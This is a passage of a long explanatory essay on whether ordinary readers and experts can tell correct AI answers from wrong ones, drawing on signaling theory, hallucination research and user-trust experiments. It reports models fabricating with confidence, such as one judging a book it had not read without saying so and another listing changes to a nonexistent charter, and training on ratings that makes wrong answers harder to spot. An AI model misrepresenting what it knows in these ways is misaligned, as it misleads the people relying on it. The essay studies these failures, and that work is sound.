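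Scientists use models for ideas. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic researchers sent to ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, these scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate. They followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, for example by asking it to clarify, check or revise something, and did so more often when a request called for greater expertise. They may also have checked output from the other two thirds, because a scientist who closes the chat and runs an experiment sends no follow-up message.

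### Where checking costs more than it saves

The volunteers at Stack Overflow had the opposite problem, because bad answers took them far longer to check than they took others to produce. In the customer record example, with a model that is right 80 percent of the time, the better check would not be worthwhile if it cost more than £6.20. A check that cost more than £10 would never be worthwhile, however accurate the model, because the woman could do the whole job by hand for £10.

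Researchers may be tempted to skip checks that take this much effort. In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik (2026) writes that "verification debt" builds up when researchers carry a model's contributions into later claims or decisions without enough scrutiny. A model can produce hypotheses, methods and code within minutes, while experts need much longer to evaluate them. Celik adds that researchers may also lack the expertise or attention to check them, and may feel that they understand more than they do.

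For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, drawn largely from Google and Google DeepMind, surveyed 637 active scientists in the United States and Britain and studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists said they used some form of AI every day. About three quarters said it saved them time, according to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) points out that the much-quoted average saving of nearly seven hours a week covers only the scientists who reported saving time.

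Checking takes up part of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89 percent of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking the output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. For a scientist who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. A little over half therefore spend a quarter or less of the time they save on checking, and for them at least, the answers seem to be worth the time it takes to check them.

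These are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the team recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The hours also exclude the cost of mistakes that got past the checks. For the woman with the customer record, those mistakes cost more on average (£1.80) than the check did (£1).

The survey also found that 41 percent of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Some 44 percent said the main obstacle in their research had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. A longer backlog doesn't mean the hypotheses are bad. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study hadn't measured their quality, but that many seemed worth considering.

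Even good hypotheses may add little if nobody has time to test them. Sina's report imagines a research group that used to come up with ten promising candidates a month and test eight, but with AI comes up with a hundred and tests ten. Suppose one candidate in five is true. If the group picks at random, its ten tests will confirm two on average, whether it picks from ten candidates or a hundred. A ranking that doubled the share of true candidates among the ten tested would raise that to four. But if all hundred sound equally plausible and the group has nothing else to judge them by, it can't rank them, and the extra candidates are worth nothing to it. Codreanu thinks AI could help with the ranking by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value.

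Checking an answer takes more work in some fields than in others. Codreanu told Hall that a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but that checking a model's prediction about a protein requires making the protein and testing it in a living system. Gamble says that in the physical sciences, checking the model's output is the experiment. This may already be influencing what scientists choose to study. Nearly half of those in the survey said that AI encouraged them to take on safer, more incremental projects, which Sina describes as ones with plenty of data and results that are relatively easy to verify.

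## Why wrong answers look like right ones

Readers used to save themselves some checking by looking at how well an answer was written. Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2022 that this no longer worked. The first step of the argument, that right and wrong answers share the same form, is much the same claim. Economists' theory of when good presentation is evidence of quality helps explain what readers have lost.

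### Why polish was once evidence

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what employers can learn from a qualification when they can't tell how good a worker is before hiring. In his example, a weaker worker is worth 1 to an employer and a stronger worker 2. Each unit of education costs a weaker worker 1, in money and effort, and a stronger worker half that.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A weaker worker who got the education would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 she can earn without it, so she doesn't get it. A stronger worker would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he does. Employers then find that educated workers are better, although in this example education teaches nobody anything useful. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would have the same effect.

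Even an expensive signal like this works only if it costs the better senders less. If education cost both groups half a unit of pay, everyone would get 1.5 units, and employers could no longer tell the groups apart.

The same reasoning applies to writing. Suppose a polished forum answer takes an hour for someone who knows the subject and five hours for someone who has to bluff, and either would spend up to three hours to win readers' approval. Only the person who knows the subject will write one. If a model can write the answer in a minute, both will post one. If one poster in five knows the subject, the chance that a polished answer comes from someone who does then falls from 100 percent to 20. In practice, polish was never this reliable a signal, since some experts write badly and some frauds write well, but it could still have a likelihood ratio above 1.

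A language model's own answers never met Spence's condition. A wrong answer takes the same few seconds of computing as a right one.

### What happened when writing became cheap

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the change on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. A language model scored all the proposals from before ChatGPT's release, and about two fifths of the later ones, on a scale from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on how closely the proposal fitted the job, for example whether the freelancer had clearly read the details.

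Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, each extra point on a proposal's score improved a freelancer's chances of being hired about as much as asking for $9 less. From late March 2024, an extra point helped only as much as asking for about $3 less. Freelancers who spent longer on their proposals used to score higher and were also more likely to complete the job successfully. By 2024, a high score no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

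Even before ChatGPT, correct English, a professional tone and a mention of relevant skills made no measurable difference to what employers would pay. This fits Spence's theory, because a freelancer could paste one good general proposal into a hundred applications, while tailoring a proposal took fresh effort each time. Similarly, *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, found that models improved weaker applicants' letters the most, but mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters, so the applicants got no more interviews.

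In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined 5.8 million job applications on Freelancer.com from the months around 19 April 2023, when the site gave some paying members an AI tool for writing cover letters. Afterwards, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job description and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't see who had used it. Employers gave more weight to the site's reputation scores, which favours established freelancers over newcomers.

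It is less clear how much harm this did. Galdin and Silbert simulated the pre-ChatGPT market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth for ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall number of hires, in pay or in how many jobs freelancers completed in the five months after the tool arrived. The results are compatible because the simulation mostly changes who gets the jobs and lowers the overall hiring rate by only 1.5 percent, but the shift towards weaker freelancers remains a simulated result.

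In science, the link between complex writing and quality seems to have reversed for some papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, often before peer review. They used word choice in abstracts to identify papers whose authors had probably used a language model, and measured the writing's complexity by sentence and word length. They then checked which preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have appeared in one if they were written without a model, but less likely if they were written with one. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

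Publication within 18 months is a crude measure of quality, and the method misses authors who heavily edit what a model has written. Researchers who use models may also differ from those who don't in ways that affect their chances of publication. If the reversal is real, complex prose in a model-assisted paper has a likelihood ratio below 1, which makes it evidence against the paper's quality, so the reversal does not quite support step 1. For readers who can't tell whether a model helped write a paper, the opposite tendencies in the two kinds of paper partly cancel out.

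### Asking for something that still costs effort

One response is to ask for a different signal. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The conference received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years. Its public list for 2027 contains 1,665, even though no author may submit more than five.

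Authors must now put their names on their submissions, let the organisers publish them straight away, and send a video. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one author explaining the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may prepare their slides with AI, but a person must give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

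A half-hour talk takes little effort for someone who understands the proof and much more for someone who would first have to learn the field, so it meets Spence's condition. Names and publication work through reputation. Spence limited his theory to people who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, whereas many researchers who submit to the same conference every year have such a reputation to lose.

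The video is better evidence of whether the author understands the proof than of whether the proof is correct. A person may submit a sound proof that a model wrote and be unable to explain it, and a clear speaker may have overlooked a mistake. STOC mainly wants speakers who can answer questions about their work, and it describes the new rules as experiments.

### How training produces fluent mistakes

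None of this explains why a model makes mistakes, or why those mistakes are so well written. Kalai and colleagues start with a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. They compare writing true statements with sorting true statements from false ones.

Their imaginary sorting test is half true statements and half plausible false ones, chosen at random. The model counts a statement as true if the probability it would give to writing that statement is above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible false statements. The better the model's writing, the better it must be at this test. Put the other way round:

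error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − calibration gap

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days when she forecasts a 70 percent chance of it. The gap in the formula is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of such statements in real text. This gap is usually small in a base model. If the model gave those statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling that probability down or up would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements.

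A birthday shows how the formula works. Suppose a model has read nothing about when a certain man was born, so it gives each of the 365 possible dates, 364 of them wrong, a probability of 1 in 365. That is just under the threshold of 1 in 364, so it sorts every date as false. It missorts only the right date, but that date makes up half the test, so its sorting error rate is 50 percent. No date is above the threshold, so the calibration gap is zero. By the formula, at least 99.7 percent of the birthdays it writes for him will be wrong. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7 percent.

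The factor of two comes from how the test is built. The 364 wrong dates together make up half of it, so each makes up 1/728. A wrong date that the model rates above the threshold makes up more than 1/364 of the model's output, at least twice its share of the test.

A model can recognize misspellings much more easily than errors in facts that follow no pattern. With enough English in its training data, it can distinguish "Greetings" from "Greatings", so it can write a correctly spelled sentence that contains a made-up date. This is the main reason step 1 is true for such facts.

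Other mistakes happen because models receive text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. Asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in steps before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Better models can eliminate mistakes like this, but reasoning can't produce a person's birthday if the model has never come across it.

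Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are using an idea from the mathematician Alan Turing. If a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species she has caught only once, about one in five of her next catches should be a species new to her. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in a model's training text indicates how many others are missing altogether. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

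Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised account of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026. They say that follow-up experiments largely confirm the relationship. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, for instance, because every capital appears many times in the training text. But they have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned in several places, likely because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

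Mistakes are still avoidable. A program could use a calculator for arithmetic and a list of known answers for other questions, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. It would be a badly calibrated predictor of text, and the formula rules out error-free writing only for well-calibrated ones.

### Why later training leaves mistakes in

Developers could use later training to teach a model to admit ignorance. But most of the tests they use to compare models reward guessing, since a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for a passable answer that contains falsehoods.

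Two of OpenAI's smaller models show this effect. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, so it ranks higher by accuracy. But Kalai and colleagues point out that o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer mistakes because it often declined to answer.

Their remedy is to tell the model how a test will score it. The instructions might ask for an answer only if the model is more than 90 percent confident, because a mistake loses nine points and a right answer earns one. The woman with the customer record faced the same nine-to-one stakes. The *Nature* article calls a test with such instructions an open-rubric test, but concedes that ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

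Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters can only reward what looks right to them. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models this way on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The models became no better at the tasks, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. Those models were much weaker than today's, and training on human ratings has also reduced some kinds of error, such as common misconceptions. Still, if raters penalise the mistakes they notice, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they miss. Wrong answers could then become rarer but harder to tell from right ones.

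### Signals that the prose leaves out

A model may state a guess and a well-supported fact in the same tone even when its internal probabilities for them differ widely, and chatbot users normally don't see those probabilities. With multiple-choice questions, researchers can read off the probability a model gives each option. Charts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that these probabilities were well calibrated in the base model but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers.

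The probabilities are harder to interpret when answers are ordinary sentences. "He was born on 3 July" and "His birthday is 3 July" make the same claim, but the model gives each wording its own probability. Researchers can address this by asking the same question many times and grouping the answers by meaning. The uncertainty among the groups, measured in bits, is called *semantic entropy*. It is 0 bits if ten answers all give the same date and 3.3 bits if they give ten different dates, in which case the model is almost certainly guessing. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would also have shown that it was guessing.

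Kalai and colleagues tried a simpler version on four leading models from late 2025, using SimpleQA questions. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If it judged them consistent, the first counted as its answer. Otherwise, it gave no answer. The table shows the results as percentages of all questions, calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point or two.

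| Model | Asked once: right | wrong | no answer | Asked twice: right | wrong | no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Asking twice is a useful but imperfect check. It missed about a third of the wrong answers from the first three models and about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. It also discarded some right answers, from about 8 percent of them for Claude Opus 4.5 to 27 percent for Grok 4. The answers Gemini 3 Pro gave were right 72 percent of the time when it was asked once and 87 percent of the time when two attempts agreed.

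A reader can do something similar, without knowing the subject, by asking her question again in a new conversation and comparing the answers. But this catches only mistakes that vary between answers. A model that has learned a misconception from its training text may repeat it every time, and most of the wrong answers that remain in the right half of the table are ones the model gave twice.

Whether a model answers at all can also be informative. When instructed to make its best guess, Claude Opus 4.5 got 46 percent of all questions right instead of 37. If the extra right answers all came from questions it had previously declined, it got about a quarter of those right, compared with 55 percent of the ones it had chosen to answer. So the model had declined questions it was more likely to get wrong, which helped readers even though they saw no difference in the tone of its answers.

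All four models were still overconfident. When the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75 or 90 percent confidence, each would have scored better by never answering. But these were hard questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. We can't infer much from the results about how often the same models would be wrong on easier questions, such as how to copy a Python list. Newer models have also since replaced these four models.

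A small test of a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, suggests that the problem persists. The tester bought a copy of *Doctor Fry*, a 1977 biography of an English headmaster. The publisher had printed only 2,000 copies, and the tester could find no digital version. The tester then asked the model what it thought of the biographer's description of Fry's cricket. The model found school records online showing that Fry had played for his school's team, and judged that the biographer had been slightly generous to him. According to the tester, its comments had nothing to do with the book's contents. Whatever setting the tester chose for how long it should reason, the model didn't mention that it hadn't read the book.

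This was a single question, chosen to catch the model out, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. The tester also kept the details of the mistakes private in order to reuse the test, so other people would need a copy of the book to confirm them. In a second attempt, the tester asked the model to be humble and to avoid unsupported claims. At one setting, it admitted that it couldn't see the text. At the others, it gave much the same verdict as before but called it cautious or tentative. A reader who took those words as a sign of where the model's knowledge ended would have been misled.

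## How well ordinary readers tell right answers from wrong ones

Experiments can test the first two steps of the argument. If right and wrong answers share the same form, and readers can judge only form, then people without special knowledge should accept wrong answers as often as right ones. In most experiments they accepted right answers slightly more often, but in one they accepted wrong answers more often.

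### Discrimination and trust

*Discrimination* is accepting right answers more often than wrong ones. *Trust* is how readily a reader accepts answers, right or wrong. Someone who believes everything a model writes has high trust and no discrimination.

Suppose a reader judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and then another 200 with footnotes. The table shows how many she accepts.

| | Without footnotes | With footnotes |
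|---|---|---|
| Right answers (100) | 60 | 75 |
| Wrong answers (100) | 50 | 65 |

With footnotes, she accepts 15 more answers of each kind. She trusts the answers more, but she still accepts just 10 more right answers than wrong ones, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 55 percent to 54. A researcher who asked her only how much she trusted the answers would have counted the footnotes as a success.

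Extra trust can still be useful. If the model were right 95 percent of the time, she would accept 19 more right answers for every additional wrong one because of the footnotes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake would harm her.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight two-choice factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw a reply from an imaginary assistant called Theta before giving their own answer. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, but participants weren't told this. Replies came with an explanation generated with GPT-4o, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

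| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | +5 |
| With both | 80% | 77% | +3 |

In the first row, participants agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer was often the one participants would have guessed anyway. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), which also used an assistant called Theta, similarly reports that participants were more confident when Theta was wrong and spent less time on those questions.

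This reversal counts against step 2. A bare "yes" and a bare "no" have practically the same form, so participants who preferred one to the other were judging content, though badly.

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report no statistically significant difference. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

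Most of the benefit seems to have gone to people who opened the sources. Participants did so only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never did. They agreed with 82 percent of right answers and 63 percent of wrong ones when they opened at least one source, compared with 75 and 76 percent when they opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

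Readers who checked answers by opening a source still missed 63 percent of the wrong answers here, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. If people checked a model that is right 80 percent of the time and did no better than this, 84 percent of the answers they accepted would be right, which is still too low for the woman with the customer record. People might miss fewer wrong answers on questions that don't mislead them.

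Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One of the three included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Readers could have caught this mistake with simple division. Participants still agreed with 70 percent of the self-contradictory replies, compared with 83 percent of the wrong replies whose explanations were consistent. With only three contradictory explanations, part of that difference may be due to the particular questions.

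In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people put questions to ChatGPT directly and could ask it anything else they liked. They eventually agreed with 33 of its 34 right first answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones much better than people in the larger experiment did, though 13 wrong answers are too few for a firm estimate. Participants then tried again with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain its answer step by step or say why it might be wrong. They kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

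### Confidence without knowledge

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, all now old models. The researchers chose exam-style multiple-choice and trivia questions to cover the full range from near-guesses to near-certainties, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right.

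The measure of discrimination was how often a reader would give a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A reader who guessed would do so 50 percent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so 59 or 60 percent of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time.

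A reader could score 59 percent by sorting answers into "probably right" and "probably wrong", and placing 59 percent of the right answers and 59 percent of the wrong ones correctly. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, 85 percent of the answers she calls "probably right" will be right, but so will 74 percent of those she calls "probably wrong". These rates are so close that she would seldom have reason to treat the two groups differently. Someone who sorted 75 percent of each kind correctly, roughly what the models' internal probabilities would allow, would have groups that were 92 and 57 percent right.

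On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82 percent of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, the model had been right 39 percent of the time, compared with about half the time across all these questions, so participants had some sense of when to doubt it. However, the answers they chose instead were right only 33 percent of the time.

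A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, and the shortest replies were a single sentence with no reasons. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling which were right. They scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with none, a difference that could be due to chance. The table of footnotes shows the same pattern.

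Wording also strongly affected people's ratings. They gave lower probabilities to answers that began "I am not sure" than to ones that began "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people told right answers from wrong ones better and were less overconfident. So readers can use expressions of doubt if these appear in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. For the models tested in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence averaged 88 percent, but only 79 percent of answers were right, and overconfidence grew as the questions got harder.

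### Labels and links

Chatbot developers could show readers how confident the model is, or where its claims come from. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas in *When Should I Trust This?* on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a drug for high blood pressure. In the wrong versions, it recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high.

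People rated the right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. A person who saw a right answer would have given a higher rating than a person who saw a wrong one only about 55 times in 100, counting ties as half. Once the researchers revealed which answers were correct, trust in the wrong ones fell sharply.

Some screenshots carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a cautious sentence. People who saw high confidence rated the answer 3.77 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it 3.62. That difference was about as large as the difference between ratings of right and wrong answers. But the researchers had attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so following the labels could not have helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The labels didn't prompt people to look harder at the answers either,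 since the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers didn't change reliably with the label. The experiment shows that labels affect trust, but not how much accurate labels would help. The matched wording in Steyvers and colleagues' study is more encouraging on that question.

Source icons did no better. People who saw them rated answers only slightly higher than people who saw certain confidence signs. Participants saw screenshots and couldn't click the icons, so this tested the effect of seeing source icons, not of reading the sources.

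Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight young users, who disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and one thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, 79 percent were at least moderately confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy. That confidence may be less misplaced than the experiment suggests, because nearly all of them said they verified at least some answers, most often by looking for more information online, which the experiment didn't allow.

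Useless links can also increase trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search summaries. Adding references increased trust in the answers, and it made no difference whether the references were valid, broken or invented. Highlighting parts of an answer to show the model's confidence in them reduced trust, even when the highlighting signalled high confidence. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that even randomly chosen citations increased trust. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

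Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, which seems to conflict with these results. But their sources were genuine, so a participant who opened one had a fair chance of finding a fact that contradicted Theta. Bad links don't offer that chance, and readers who never click can't tell them from genuine ones.

In everyday use, chatbot answers may rarely include a link that readers can follow. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations dating from 2023 to 2025. Among answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and drew a reply from the user, 31.9 percent appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a web address. Some links that users could see at the time may be missing from the collections. In their replies,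 users questioned or disputed 28.7 percent of the same answers. The logs don't show whether those were the wrong ones, or how many other answers people looked up without mentioning it.

### Why good prose feels true

When something is easy to take in, people tend to mistake that ease, which psychologists call *processing fluency*, for a sign of truth. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate plausible statements on three occasions, a couple of weeks apart. The students rated repeated statements as truer over time, whether the statements were true or false. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily read ones true slightly more often.

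Readers have some reason to trust statements that are easy to take in. A person probably hears true statements more often than false ones, so a familiar statement is somewhat more likely to be true. This trust is misplaced when something other than truth makes a statement easy to take in, and a language model makes nearly everything it writes easy to take in.

None of the chatbot experiments varied fluency alone, so they don't establish that fluency explains their results. A longer explanation may read smoothly, but it also seems to offer more reasons, so readers who trust it may be responding to those apparent reasons as well as to its style.

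In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim about fluency, which is that evaluators became less able to recognise errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. Three members of the research team judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds, with 23 questions in all. The conclusion may well be right, but this study can't establish it, because nobody varied or measured how fluent the answers were. The questions and scoring forms also changed from round to round, so any change in what the evaluators noticed could have come from those instead.

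The study is more useful as a record of what attentive people overlook. The evaluators were academics who knew they were assessing chatbots, and they still tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were poor. One question was about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, then listed changes to it anyway. None of the three evaluators remarked on the contradiction.

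### How far the first two steps hold

Most of the models in these experiments are out of date. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used newer ones, with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in October 2025. Each of the 599 participants judged 18 exchanges, which included true answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. The researchers produced the false answers by giving each model a true answer and having it write a false version, which kept differences in topic and format small. Participants still rated the false answers as less accurate. Because the answers differed so little in form, participants were probably relying on what they already knew or found believable. But falsehoods that a model is told to write may be easier to spot than its own mistakes, so this result doesn't show that readers would do as well in practice.

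The same people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they recognised the false ones as less accurate. They also gave no extra credit to the answers of a system that sometimes refused, as they might have if they had taken its refusals as a sign of care. A real model's refusals can be such a sign, as they were for Claude Opus 4.5. AI advice may also make readers less willing to admit their own ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people were less willing to answer "I don't know" to questions about films when they could get a model's advice. The researchers chose questions that were hard for people and likely to make the model invent an answer.

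Steyvers, Warren and Nahar and their colleagues all found that ordinary readers favour right answers, so right and wrong answers are not literally "indistinguishable". Step 2 is the weak point, because readers bring some knowledge to almost any question and use it. But their advantage is small. It might move a reader from 80 percent to 85, and it can become a disadvantage on questions where common sense misleads. For someone who reads an answer once and moves on, step 4 is wrong by only a few percentage points.

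A reader who checks an answer can do better than these averages. She can compare its figures with its conclusion, since a contradiction is strong evidence of a mistake and she can find one without knowing the subject. She can also open any link and see whether the page supports the claim. She should give little weight to the mere presence of a link, less to phrases such as "experts agree", and none to length. Asking the model to explain further seems mainly to make people surer of what they already thought, so she would probably learn more by asking her question again in a new conversation.

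These methods have limits. The wrong answer about the blood-pressure drug did not contradict itself. Like the right answer, it listed the doses in order and ended by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional. Someone who didn't know the drug would have had to look up the dose to catch the error, but a pharmacist would probably have questioned the first number.

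## What experts can see that other readers cannot

Experts can judge an answer's content as well as its form, often without working out the answer themselves. Step 2 of the argument assumes that a reader can judge only form. Warren and colleagues showed chatbot users wrong answers, including one that calculated a block's acceleration by multiplying force by mass instead of dividing. If a force of 20 newtons pushes a 4-kilogram block across smooth ice, the block's acceleration is 20 ÷ 4, or 5 metres per second squared. A model that multiplies gets 80, and it can set out its working just as neatly.

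A physicist can see in several ways that 80 is wrong. If the block fell off a table, its weight of about 40 newtons would make it accelerate at about 10 metres per second squared, so half that force can't make it accelerate at 80. She can also notice that, by the model's formula, a block twice as heavy would accelerate twice as fast, when heavier things are actually harder to get moving. This second check takes a few seconds and is enough to show that the answer is wrong. A reader who has forgotten the formula but has pushed a loaded shopping trolley could do it too.

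Right and wrong answers are about equally likely to have a neat layout, so the layout's likelihood ratio is about 1. But a formula that makes heavier objects accelerate faster almost never appears in a right answer, so its ratio is close to zero.

### How experts find mistakes

Experts know where mistakes are likely to be. A model may go wrong when a question differs slightly from a famous one. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, repeat an example in which someone told GPT-4o that a dead cat is put in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50 percent, which fits Schrödinger's thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive.

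Mistakes like the one about the dead cat also occur in harder subjects. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. One problem, set in a four-dimensional spacetime, closely resembled a published calculation in five dimensions. Agents running Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the published formulas without adapting them. A specialist who knew the earlier paper would look for this mistake and could recognize it from the exponents. In ordinary space, for example, gravity weakens with the square of distance, but with one more dimension of space it would weaken with the cube. A stronger agent, running Opus 5.5, made a similar mistake on another problem, taking its starting data from a related paper although the question specified different data.

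It is harder to notice what an answer leaves out. Collins and Thorne describe the early days of the TEA laser, a type of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram would naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser wouldn't work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting wire short, which was essential, but most people copied the arrangement before they understood why. An answer based on the diagram could have been correct in every detail and still useless, and only someone who had spent time with a group that had a working laser would have noticed the omission.

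Collins, a sociologist who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, once sent some of them a paper that attacked the standard method of detecting the waves. A physics professor had written it, and one recipient remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The recipients still declined to study it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's contributors seemed to cite mainly one another, and the paper made a familiar type of attack on relativity that the field no longer took seriously. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make these judgements mostly by talking to one another, and that language models, which learn from written text, miss most of this talk.

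These physicists were deciding what to read rather than looking for mistakes, and some acknowledged that they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein. Most of their clues concerned where a paper came from, such as an obscure journal or an unknown author. A model's answer has no such clues, so an expert has to rely more on its content, which takes longer.

### Does anyone who can check need the answer?

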